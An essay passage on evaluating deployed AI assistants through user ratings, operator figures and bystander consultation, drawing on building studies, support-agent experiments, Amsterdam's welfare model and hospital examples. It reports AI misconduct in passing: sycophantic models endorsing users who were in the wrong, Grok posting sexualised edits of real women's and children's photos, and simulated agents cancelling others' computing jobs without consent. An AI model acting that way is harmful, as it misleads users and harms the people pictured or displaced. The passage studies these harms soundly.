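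The objection is stronger when somebody acts on the evaluation, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a version that its test users had liked. But those users had approved of individual answers, and nobody had asked them whether they wanted an assistant that would encourage their worst impulses. OpenAI could have offered the flattering version as an option, but people in a mental health crisis might be the most likely to choose it, and it could harm them. Withdrawing it seems right to me only because the alternative was worse, since millions of people had received the new behaviour without choosing it.

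The argument from users' choice has two other limits. An employer who pays for a programmer's time has a legitimate interest in how long the work takes, even if the programmer enjoys it. And when a user has no choice of assistant, her continued use isn't evidence that it suits her.

Evaluators should also be careful when they check complaints against measurements. A manager who learns that measurements can override the views of satisfied users may conclude that they can also override those of dissatisfied ones, and tell nine people in Brisbane who feel cold that the temperature reading shows they are wrong. Whether a measurement should prevail depends on the question being asked, not on whether the answer is welcome.

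### Which questions belong to whom

For the hospital's assistant, the division might look like this:

| Question | Who or what should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did it treat you with respect? | The patient | Nobody else experienced the conversation |
| How much effort did it take? | The patient | A log shows minutes and messages, but not strain |
| Did you get what you came for? | The patient, after the appointment | Only she knows what she wanted |
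| Did it save you time? | A comparison with similar patients who phoned | She can't observe the booking she didn't make |
| Was an earlier appointment free? | The appointment book | The assistant showed her only some of the options |
| Was its medical information correct? | A clinician who checks the transcript | A confident error sounds like a correct answer |
| Did it report its own failures? | A random check of finished bookings | She can't complain about what it left out |

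The third question is the least clear-cut. A patient who wanted "the right doctor" may need a clinician to tell her whether she saw one, but she still has the final say on whether she got what she wanted. If she asked for a female doctor and didn't get one, an evaluator shouldn't record the booking as a success, even if it was medically ideal.

When measured results are equal and nothing else is at stake, users' preference is a good enough reason to choose one style of AI assistance over another. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), for example, people solving problems made similar progress with two styles but had a better impression of one.

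The hospital will learn most if it links each patient's answer to her own booking, with her consent, as in a diagnostic POE. Suppose it does this for 1,000 patients:

| | Right clinic | Wrong clinic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Dissatisfied | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The overall rates were similar, with 80% of patients satisfied and 83% of bookings correct, but 120 of the 170 patients with a wrong booking were satisfied. A hospital that investigated only complaints would therefore miss most of its errors. Dissatisfaction is still a useful signal, since 25% of the dissatisfied patients had a wrong booking, compared with 15% of the satisfied ones. Another 150 patients were dissatisfied even though their booking was correct, and somebody will have to ask them why, because the appointment book doesn't show what upset them.

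## Testing what the operator reports

A hospital can check what patients say about its booking assistant against its own records, but somebody has to check those too. As the operator, the hospital sees what the assistant costs, how many chats it handles, how many patients complain and how much staff time it saves. It is less likely to see the patients who gave up, or the receptionist who quietly corrected a booking. In the 1990s, a British project called Probe documented similar blind spots among people who run buildings.

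### What the Probe studies compared

Probe (Post-occupancy Review Of Buildings and their Engineering) began in 1995. Building Services Journal regularly described promising new buildings, and its editorial panel suggested going back to see how they had turned out. The journal and the British government shared the cost, and independent investigators did the surveys. By 1999 the investigators had studied 16 buildings, including offices, university buildings, a courthouse and a medical centre, and named the buildings when they published the results.

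In *Probe Strategic Review 1999 Final Report 4*, Bordass, Leaman and Ruyssevelt (1999) explain that the team looked at each building's energy use, technical performance and the opinions of its staff and managers. The team gave a two-page questionnaire to about 100 to 125 people in each of the larger buildings and collected it the same day, so more than 95% usually answered. They compared the scores with those from a set of 50 buildings.

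All of the buildings were said to be energy-efficient, but their energy use was more often disappointing than good. One reason was that lights, fans and pumps ran for much longer than the designers had expected, because leaving them on caused the least trouble. The managers could not easily notice this, because few buildings had separate meters for their main equipment, and people rarely read the meters that did exist.

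Even an operator that reads its bills can be wrong about its own costs, which it has every reason to watch. Leaman (2013), in *Building Performance Evaluation*, mentions an office building, St Philips' Place, where nobody had properly commissioned a check meter and the occupiers overspent on electricity by £385,000 in five years.

The Probe buildings were probably better than most. The journal's editor had to find them interesting, the investigators had to think them worth studying, and the occupier had to agree. A badly run building would have been less likely to get through all three stages, so these faults may be more common elsewhere.

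### Why the Elizabeth Fry Building did well

The Elizabeth Fry Building, at the University of East Anglia in Norwich, had the highest comfort score of the 15 Probe buildings compared, at 5.12 on a scale from 1 to 7, against a benchmark of 3.96. It opened in 1995 and cost no more than usual to build. It has thick insulation, triple glazing and few air leaks. Fresh air reaches the rooms through hollow concrete floors, whose mass keeps the temperature steady. Three boilers of the size used in houses, one of them a spare, heat all four storeys.

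The building was well designed but did not work well at first. Standeven, Cohen and colleagues (1998) report in *Elizabeth Fry Building* that the original controls did not let the maintenance team see how the systems were behaving, because someone had cut the display from the budget. Installers had also put temperature sensors at the wrong end of the floor slabs. The university replaced the controls, and researchers monitored the building for 20 months and met regularly with its users and designers. The maintenance team learned, for example, that they rarely needed to heat the slabs overnight, because the ventilation expelled the surplus heat the next day.

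| Year | Gas used for heating, adjusted for weather (kWh per square metre) |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 73 |
| 1996 | 53 |
| 1997 | 33 |

Gas use for heating fell by 55% in two years with the same walls, windows and boilers. The building was also filling up with people and computers, which give off heat, so better management may not explain the whole drop. But an evaluator who judged the design on its first year would have badly underrated it.

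The comfort scores also partly reflected how the university used the building. Most of the 41 staff who answered had a window seat, many had their own office, and only half worked there five days a week. *Test of Time* (Bunn and Bordass, 2012) reports a repeat survey from 2011, in which the building was still more comfortable than average. But its score for summer temperature had fallen from 5.30 to 4.24, and for noise from 5.05 to 4.24. The university had added more people and created open-plan offices, and buses now drove past.

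In *Beyond the performance gap*, Patel and Green (2020) point out that the two surveys were therefore not comparable. They criticise evaluators more generally for treating a building as a fixed object whose design determines how people behave in it. On that view, the university was partly responsible for the score in both surveys.

### Good management in a difficult building

Tanfield House in Edinburgh, a very deep, air-conditioned, open-plan office full of clerical staff, ranked second for comfort. Buildings like that usually make people unhappy. Staff rated their control over heating, lighting and so on at 1.7 out of 7, well below the benchmark of 2.6. Bordass and colleagues attribute the building's comfort to thoughtful design and managers who dealt with problems quickly, so that people seldom needed to adjust anything themselves.

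Staff at Marston Books, in Abingdon, disliked their automatic lighting system and had some trouble with glare, but their office still came first of the eight buildings rated for overall satisfaction. Before the move, the managers and the architect had held meetings in the new building to explain how everything worked.

Bordass and colleagues conclude that designers and clients tend to expect technology to take care of the basics with little effort from management. In their experience, technology makes more work for management, because each added system needs looking after. Only a small proportion of the occupiers they met could afford to run a complex building as well as Tanfield House was run.

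Some statistics support this. In the 1999 figures, buildings where staff thought management dealt effectively with complaints also tended to be rated more comfortable, and the complaint-handling rating accounted for about 30% of the variation in comfort between buildings. That fell to 18% in the later figures in *Assessing building performance in use 4* (Leaman and Bordass, 2001). As with Leaman's productivity figures, both ratings came from the same questionnaire, which weakens the evidence. The case for management rests more on particular buildings than on the correlation, and it is fairly convincing at the Elizabeth Fry Building, where gas use was measured and the design stayed the same.

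### Whether to blame the model or the deployment

The operator writes an AI model's instructions, connects it to an appointment book, and decides whether a patient can get through to a person. If patients dislike the result, the cause may be one of those decisions rather than the model. Comparing the same version of the model under two operators can help show which it is.

Suppose two hospitals use the same model to book appointments, and each checks 1,000 requests.

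| Requests booked correctly | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 720 of 800 (90%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| Complicated | 120 of 200 (60%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| All | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

Hospital B looks 24 points worse, but much of that is because it gets more complicated requests. With Hospital A's mix of requests, Hospital B would have booked 78% correctly, 6 points below Hospital A. The remaining difference is all in the complicated requests. Perhaps Hospital A tells the assistant to pass them to a receptionist, while Hospital B tells it to keep trying.

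Hospital B could test this by using Hospital A's instructions for a random half of its patients, with receptionists ready to take the calls. If its success rate with complicated requests rises towards 60%, the deployment was at fault. If nothing changes, the cause may be another difference between the hospitals, such as the appointment software.

If both hospitals' systems fail in the same way, such as by choosing the wrong clinic whenever a patient writes in Welsh, the model is the most likely cause. But both hospitals could have made the same mistake in their instructions, so the next test would be to try a different model with the instructions unchanged.

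Developers shouldn't use this comparison as an excuse. Bordass and colleagues advise designers not to build systems that need more management than they are likely to get. A model that serves patients well only when an expert rewrites its instructions every week has a similar weakness, even if one excellent hospital gets good results from it. An evaluator should test a model with an ordinary operator before recommending it widely.

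### What the operator's figures can hide

Most figures an operator collects describe its own workload. They help it run the service, but each can improve while the service gets worse.

| What the operator sees | What it may miss | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per chat | Work that has moved to patients or to another department | Cost per problem solved, including corrections |
| Number of chats | People who came back because the first attempt failed | Number of different people and different problems |
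| Complaints | People who gave up, never noticed the error or, as captive users, were afraid to complain | Follow-up calls to a random sample |
| Staff time | Checking and correcting the assistant's work | Time for the whole task, from the first message to the final correction |

Staff time is probably the easiest to misread. Schwartz and Waters note that a correct answer may still need so much checking that an apparent time saving becomes extra work. They cite a field study of generative AI in a workplace where people took on a wider range of tasks and juggled several at once instead of gaining free time. The workers found their work more intense and fragmented, but their manager might have seen only the higher output.

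### Customer support agents with AI suggestions

Customer support is a good place to compare these measures because companies record nearly everything. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), an early and influential study, used data on 5,172 support agents working for a large American software company, most of them in the Philippines. Over the autumn and winter of 2020–21, the company gave many of these agents an assistant built on GPT-3, a model now several generations old. The assistant suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

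With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour, up about 0.3 from roughly 2. They finished each chat faster and handled more chats at once. The share of problems they resolved rose by only 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which could have been chance.

The gains varied widely between agents. Less skilled agents resolved about 30% more problems an hour with the assistant, and agents with two months' experience who used it did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly, yet they followed the assistant's suggestions more over time. This worries Brynjolfsson and colleagues because the developer had trained the assistant on the best agents' chats. If those agents stop finding their own solutions, there will be less good material to train later versions on.

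Customers became more polite in the chats and less likely to ask for a supervisor, but their satisfaction in the survey afterwards did not change. Agents, mainly the newer ones, became less likely to quit. That matters to an operator because industry estimates put turnover in contact centres at 60% a year and the cost of each departure at $10,000 to $20,000 in the United States.

Managers decided who got the assistant and when, so this was not a randomised experiment, although a pilot with about 50 agents gave similar results. The company knew how long every chat took, but its subcontractors did not consistently note whether the problem had been solved, so the researchers could calculate resolutions per hour for only some of the agents.

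### Happier customers who still came back

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and properly randomised experiment that looked at what happened after the chat. They studied 5,940 fairly new support agents at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of the agents had an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. The agents handled about 2.56 million chats in that time.

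| Measure | Typical level | Effect of giving agents the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | About 36 seconds | 8.2% shorter |
| Length of chat | Nearly 8 minutes | 1.1% shorter |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | 3.46 | 0.042 higher |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 35% | 1.2 percentage points lower |
| Customers back with the same problem within three days | 38% | No significant change |

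The improvement in ratings is small, equivalent to about four customers in every 100 giving one more star. Agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, so using them had a larger effect than having them available. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, and those who leave ratings may not be typical.

A manager could reasonably have called the assistant a success based on speed and ratings, or seen no benefit based on returning customers. Ni and colleagues argue that a quicker, more pleasant chat is worth something even if it solves no more problems, which seems fair. But the company shouldn't present the higher ratings as evidence of better solutions.

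The best fifth of agents, judged by their earlier ratings, did worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell and more of their customers contacted support again. Ni and colleagues think the assistant interrupted these agents' routine. Agents at Taobao handle several chats at once, and when the best ones used the assistant, they spent longer away from each customer later in the chat. They weren't relying on it too much, since they used it less than other agents did. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the experiment ended. The researchers recommend adapting such a rollout to agents' skill, which a company can do only if it looks beyond the average effect.

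### When "resolved" means "not passed on"

Alibaba could see that customers were returning because it tracked them for three days. Suppose a helpline with an AI assistant keeps no such records, and counts a call as resolved whenever the assistant doesn't pass it to a person. Out of 1,000 callers, the assistant passes on 200, so the helpline reports that it resolved 80%. But 300 of the other 800 call back with the same problem, so the assistant solved the problem for at most 500 callers, or 50%.

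The mistake can also make the helpline look busier and more productive. If the assistant takes those 300 repeat calls and passes on only 60, the helpline will record another 240 resolutions. Its report will then show 1,040 problems resolved out of 1,300, still 80%, although only 1,000 people had a problem. Counting people instead of chats would expose this.

Even 50% may be too high, because some of the 500 callers who never rang back will have given up. The helpline could phone a random 100 of them. If 10 say they still have the problem, about 50 of the 500 probably do too, and the best estimate falls to 45%.

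The corrected figure doesn't prove that the assistant is worse than a person. In this example, 37.5% of the callers it kept (300 of 800) called again, and at Taobao 38% of customers returned after talking to human agents. Those agents probably had harder cases, since customers had to go through a chatbot first. To compare the two, the helpline would need to randomly assign similar callers to a person or the assistant, then count how many in each group call again.

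A target makes the problem worse. The easiest way to raise the share of "resolved" chats from 80% to 95% is to hide the option to speak to a person, which solves nobody's problem and will probably annoy the people who most need help. An operator that pays its supplier or managers for "resolved" chats gives them a reason to hide it. Paying for problems that stay solved for a week would be harder to game, but would still reward them when people give up.

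### Time saved on medical notes

In customer support, the person who uses the tool and the person it is meant to help can both read the replies. Medical notes are harder to judge. Suppose a hospital buys software that drafts notes from what is said in consultations, for doctors to correct and sign. The hospital sees how long each doctor spends on notes, and the doctor knows how tiring the day was. The patient may never read the note, but could suffer if it leaves out an allergy.

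Suppose the software saves two minutes of typing per patient, and a doctor sees 20 patients a day. The hospital reports a saving of 40 minutes a day. If checking each draft takes a minute and a half, the real saving is 10 minutes. A manager who believes the 40-minute figure and adds a 15-minute appointment makes the doctor's day five minutes longer, not counting the note for the extra patient. The doctor could then end up more exhausted even though the software saves time on every note.

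Including checking time in the measurement can also mislead the hospital, because the doctor who saves the most time may be signing drafts without reading them. The hospital therefore needs to count errors as well as time saved. It could give the software to a random half of its doctors and record all the time both groups spend on notes, including in the evening. Clinicians who don't know which notes the software drafted could compare a sample from each group with recordings of the consultations, counting omissions separately from invented details. Both groups should also answer the same questions about exhaustion before the trial and some months into it.

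Patients need their own questions. The hospital could ask whether anyone had explained the recording and given them a real chance to refuse, whether the doctor paid them more attention, and whether they had held anything back because software was recording them. The last question matters most in consultations about things like addiction or domestic violence. Comparing the note with the recording would not reveal what a patient decided not to say.

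## Hearing from people who neither run nor use the assistant

When a doctor uses software to write up a consultation, the patient has no account with the software company and no way to rate the note in the product. Unless the doctor mentions the software, the patient may not know it exists. Most bystanders are in a similar position. Developers and operators usually collect opinions through the product, so they hear only from people who use it. A bystander who complains will probably complain about something other than the software, such as a long wait, and the hospital will file it as a complaint about waiting times.

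The neighbours of the San Francisco plaza could at least see what was bothering them. Bystanders of an AI system often can't, and where an evaluator should look for them depends on how the system affects them:

- **The subject of a decision or record** is the person it is about, such as a patient described in a note or a welfare applicant whose form a model scores.
- **The other person in a user's dispute** is someone the user asks for advice about, such as a sister who has stopped answering calls.
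- **People who share a resource with users** want the same limited thing, such as patients who book at the desk while an assistant fills the early appointments.

The operator's files contain the names of most subjects, and a hospital's appointment book lists everyone who got an appointment. But the other person in a dispute may appear only in a private conversation, perhaps without a surname.

### Welfare applicants in Amsterdam

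Some of the best evidence about subjects comes from Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to decide which welfare applications to investigate. It was not an assistant, and applicants never talked to it. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), it calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had claimed before. A high score sent the application to an investigator, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of the city's investigations found no wrongdoing, so the city hoped to investigate fewer people and choose them better.

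Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved Smart Check. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, opposed it. City staff had begun designing the system in 2019 but first presented it to the council in the autumn of 2021. In March 2022 the council told them to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council thought it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as age as signs of fraud, and disproportionate to use personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city running algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

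The developers removed age and some other variables, which largely dealt with the first objection. The other two objections were about whether the city should build such a system at all, so the developers could not answer them by changing the variables.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and asked the city to run tests on the confidential data. Its article *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the original model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch nationality than those with it. After the developers changed the weight of different cases in the training data, most of that gap disappeared. But when the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also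 led to more investigations, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the pilot that November.

The city's research platform gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model seemed to outperform the old method and produced fewer false alarms, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse gives a more detailed account and published its data, but it relied on the city's calculations, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. According to both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination.

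The council had judged the risk better than the professional advisers, although nothing suggests it foresaw which groups would do worse. Stopping the pilot returned applicants to caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, told Pulitzer Center that the council had always said the old process was discriminatory.

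Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have approved Smart Check because there was "too much emotion in that group". He may have been right, but an evaluator can check an argument without knowing whether the person making it is open to persuasion. The argument about proportionality was good, because even an unbiased model would have scored every applicant to find a small minority.

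### People in other users' pictures

In January 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women so that the women appeared nearly undressed. Some of the pictures showed children. Grok often posted the results publicly, in reply to the woman's own photograph. Its developer, xAI, first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers and later said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way.

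Checking users' answers against the results works for a hospital booking, but it would have revealed nothing wrong here, because the users got the pictures they asked for and the harm fell on the women pictured. Many of those women could see what had happened because the pictures were public. A woman whose colleague altered her photograph in a private chat might never find out, so complaints from the people pictured would undercount even a harm this visible.

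### The other person in an argument

Someone who asks an assistant about a quarrel gives only one side of it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, examined what happens when the assistant simply agrees. They first tested 11 models available in 2025, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On average, the models also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 online forum posts where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong.

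The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a flattering or a critical version.

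People who discussed a real conflict with the flattering version felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point (10%) less willing to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The effects were two to three times as large in most of the imagined disputes. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 50% of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

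Even so, participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and those who discussed a real conflict trusted the flattering version more and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who looked only at users' ratings would therefore have preferred the version that made apologies less likely.

The comparison probably overstates the harm from flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. There was no neutral version, and some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic than they should have been. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

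More importantly for bystanders, the researchers measured what users intended to do and did not ask the other people in the disputes what happened. Their accounts could change the picture, since an unwritten apology matters less if the two people had already made up. The researchers did find that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may partly explain the results.

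A future study could recruit pairs, such as couples or flatmates, who both agree in advance to take part. One person in each pair would discuss their next disagreement with a randomly chosen version of the assistant, and a week later the researchers would ask the other how the disagreement ended. Pairs who volunteer are probably on better terms than most, so the study might underestimate the harm. Contacting people who hadn't agreed to take part would be worse, because it could reveal that a partner or flatmate had been discussing them with a chatbot.

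### Patients who lose their place

Assistants can also harm people they never discuss, just by being good at getting things for their users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated four settings where users' AI agents, which carry out tasks for them, drew on a shared resource: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue for adding changes to shared software. It compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent that served everyone.

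The teams did worse overall in all four settings. When the agents could message each other, teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result with the computing budget, compared with 64% for a single agent. One reason was that fewer agents did anything as the teams grew.

Most of the people who lost out had agents of their own, so they were users. The clinic case comes closest to having bystanders. The clinic's calendar was full, so an agent could book an urgent patient on time only by moving someone with a routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the urgent patient got an appointment by the deadline and the displaced patient got a new one. The table shows the success rates for two of the five models.

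| How information about an urgent patient arrived | Model | One agent per patient | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one call | Opus 5 | 71% | 83% |
| All in one call | GPT-5.6-sol | 93% | 97% |
| Spread over several calls | Opus 5 | 70% | 85% |
| Spread over several calls | GPT-5.6-sol | 57% | 93% |

The researchers improved the teams' results by telling every agent to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to complete the booking before ending the call. With Opus 5, the teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent.

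This is clearly better for urgent patients. But because the calendar was full, booking more of them meant displacing more routine patients, and the measure counts a patient moved by a day the same as one moved by a month. Favoring urgent patients may be the right priority for a clinic, but an evaluator should still report how long the displaced patients waited.

In other settings too, a good total can hide people who lost out. In the computing-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

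Bystanders aren't always worse off. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and AI agents chose between roads after receiving the same warning. The agents tended to make the same decision and kept avoiding a road that had become less crowded. In one group with many agents, the average cost was 80 minutes for an agent and 44 for a person. The researchers recommend reporting costs for each type of participant as well as the group average.

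Both studies were artificial, and no real patient lost an appointment. A hospital could test for the same effect by introducing its booking assistant in randomly chosen clinics and comparing how long patients who book at the desk wait in those clinics and in the others. These patients would not need to know that the assistant existed.

### Letting anyone report a problem

The simplest way to hear from bystanders who aren't on any list is to let them come forward. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which people affected by a particular AI product report bad experiences, somebody looks for patterns in the reports, and certain patterns lead to action. They know of no such system in mainstream use for AI.

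Setting one up requires several decisions, and most of the obvious choices exclude bystanders:

1. **Decide who may report.** The organiser can accept reports from users only, from users and people close to them, or from anyone affected. One of the paper's sample reports is from somebody whose partner has heard from a chatbot for two weeks that they are a "chosen one". The partner who isn't using the chatbot may well notice the problem first.
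2. **Tell people about it.** A button inside the product reaches only users. A hospital would also need a notice at the desk or a line in every appointment letter.
3. **Choose what to ask.** A transcript helps an engineer reproduce a fault, but a bystander won't have one. The form should accept a date, a place and what went wrong.
4. **Account for who reports.** Some groups complain more readily than others, and some people will try to game the system. The organiser can take reports as they come, assume a limit on the differences between groups, or verify a sample.
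5. **Choose what will trigger action.** This could be a statistical threshold for a specific harm, or a looser search for new problems.

Patterns in complaints matter because an organisation can answer each complaint without fixing the cause that several have in common. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to banks and other companies, which have to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has resulted from looking at those complaints together, although outside researchers have found worrying trends in them. The national database for vaccine side effects, by contrast, exists to detect unusual patterns, and it has repeatedly revealed previously unknown side effects.

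### Why a count of reports needs a denominator

Suppose 10,000 patients book appointments at a hospital in a year, and 100 of them report a wait that harmed their health.

| | Booked through the assistant | Booked at the desk | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Patients | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Reports per 1,000 patients | 7.5 | 20 | 10 |

Desk patients made up 20% of patients but 40% of reports. A manager who saw only the first row would wrongly conclude that the assistant's users had the bigger problem.

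Desk patients might simply complain more readily. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show how to allow for this:

**Relative risk ≥ (group's share of reports ÷ group's share of the population) ÷ b**

Relative risk is how often the group suffers the harm compared with the whole population, and *b* is the evaluator's assumed upper limit on how readily the group reports harm compared with the average. If desk patients file up to 1.25 times as many reports for each harm as the average patient, their risk is at least 2 ÷ 1.25, or 1.6 times the average. If they file only half as many, perhaps because they don't know where to complain, their risk is 2 ÷ 0.5, or four times the average.

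The reports alone can't show which assumption is right. The hospital could find out by phoning a random sample of both groups and asking each patient whether they had a harmful wait and whether they reported it. Even if desk patients did face a higher risk, the assistant might not be the cause, because those patients may be older or have more complicated needs.

Evaluators will also want to check the reports as they arrive, but every extra check, and every extra group, adds another chance of mistaking a coincidence for a pattern. The method therefore requires stronger evidence than a single test would, so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

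Dai and colleagues tried this on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Depending on the version of the test and the size of the disparity it was set to detect, it would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after between 34 and 111 reports. The latest of these alarms would have come on 20 April 2021, before the studies that confirmed the pattern. However, the researchers already knew which side effect to look for and could estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated.

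Smart Check is a real example of how the choice of denominator can reverse a conclusion. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants, so it treated non-Dutch applicants worse. But among the people it flagged, 33% of the non-Dutch applicants and 40% of the Dutch ones were flagged by mistake. A survey of only flagged people would therefore have suggested that the model was harder on the Dutch.

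Some harms justify action even if we don't know how common they are. One sexualised picture of a child is reason enough to act, however many harmless pictures the same chatbot has produced.

### Approaching people who haven't complained

Open reports come from people who know that something went wrong and are willing to say so. To hear from others, an evaluator has to approach them.

One way is a sampled panel, for which the hospital would draw 400 names at random from everyone who sought an appointment, whichever way they booked, and ask how long they waited and how the wait affected them. If they all answered, the margin of error for a percentage would be about five points. With a panel, unlike open reports, the hospital can count the people who did not reply and phone some of them. But a panel of 400 has about a 67% chance of including nobody affected by a harm that occurs in one patient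 in 1,000, so open reports are still useful for rare faults.

Interviews suit people named in records because they may have a lot to explain. The interviewer first has to tell them what the record contains. People scored by Rotterdam's welfare algorithm could not find out whether they were on its list, or why, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). Kersing (2026) quotes a speaker on Dutch welfare who wants citizens to be able to see everything a municipality holds on them, including notes. After seeing the record, a person can say whether it is accurate and what happened because of it. The evaluator should also interview some people the system did not flag, because it may have overlooked someone who needed help.

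*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides interview questions for everyone involved with an AI system, including the communities it affects. The researchers tried their method on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance and a company's tool for labelling documents. The method seemed usable and helped them find problems specific to each tool, but they describe the evidence as early.

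Standing representatives can study a system for months and argue about its purpose, which a questionnaire doesn't allow, but they are easier to ignore or abolish than a law. Amsterdam's council spoke for roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, and the city launched its pilot despite the council's advice. The city dissolved the council in January 2024 after an evaluation found that the arrangement was not working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025), a newer advisory council has up to 12 seats, and clients or their representatives must hold at least six.

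Incident databases are the easiest source to consult because other people have already collected the cases. Dai and colleagues point out that these databases mostly contain news stories about many different AI systems, so they can show what kinds of harm are possible but not how often a particular product causes them. They tend to include events like the Grok pictures but not cases like a patient waiting an extra week.

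| Method | Main cost | Likely bias | What silence may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open reports | Publicity, and staff to sort the reports | Confident or organised people report more | No harm, or nobody knew where to report it |
| Sampled panel | A complete list of people, and repeated reminders | Busy or distrustful people don't answer | Refusal or lack of interest, which follow-up calls can partly distinguish |
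| Interviews with people named in records | Skilled interviewers, and care with private files | People may fear the organisation that holds the file | Fear of losing a benefit or a service |
| Standing representatives | Pay, training and time to study the system | Members may be more experienced or more critical than the people they represent | Protest, as when Amsterdam's council stopped engaging with the project |
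| Incident databases | Little to consult, more to maintain | Dramatic harms attract more coverage | Nobody published the story |

### Whether bystanders are too many to consult

An operator could reasonably object that it can't consult everyone its assistant affects. A booking system may change how long thousands of people wait, in most cases only slightly. Few will have an opinion about it, and the operator may fear that consulting them would let anyone delay a useful system.

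Surveying a large population is practical because a random sample can be small. A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points whether it comes from a city of 100,000 or a country of 50 million. Representatives can deal with questions that need longer discussion. Consulting people doesn't give them a veto, as Amsterdam's decision to go ahead showed. How much weight their answers should carry is a separate question.

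The objection that most bystanders are only loosely affected is harder to answer, but an operator can't know that a group's stake is trivial until somebody has checked. If an assistant delays 5,000 patients who don't use it by an average of two days, asking each of them for a verdict on AI would be pointless. But the same average could mean that 4,900 patients waited no longer than before and 100 waited an extra 100 days. A random sample of 400 would include about eight of those 100, and asking how long they waited would reveal the problem even if none of them had heard of the assistant.

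Sampling and representation are therefore enough for most people who share a resource with users, and for most people described in records. The operator doesn't need to repeat the whole exercise after every small update, as long as it keeps measuring wait times and people can still report problems.

These methods work less well for people whom nobody can list. No hospital or developer has a register of sisters whom users have complained about, and compiling one from private conversations would itself be intrusive. Studies of volunteer pairs could estimate how often flattering advice makes quarrels worse, but they could not identify the particular sister who never got an apology.

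## Reaching a judgement when the verdicts conflict

An evaluator who has heard from everyone, including the bystanders, may find that they disagree. More interviews won't necessarily resolve the disagreement, because each party can be right about its own experience. Someone still has to decide whether the assistant serves people well overall, and the answer can depend on the method they choose.

In an invented case, a housing association wants an AI assistant that takes repair requests from tenants and books the plumbers and electricians. It tries two versions. Version A offers every tenant who uses it the next free visit. Version B reserves some visits for tenants who report repairs at the office, most of whom don't use computers. These office tenants are the bystanders. Each party rates both versions on the CBE survey's scale from -3 to +3.

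| Party | People | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's staff | 20 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Users | 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Bystanders | 200 | -2.0 | 0.5 |

### Disagreements that facts could settle

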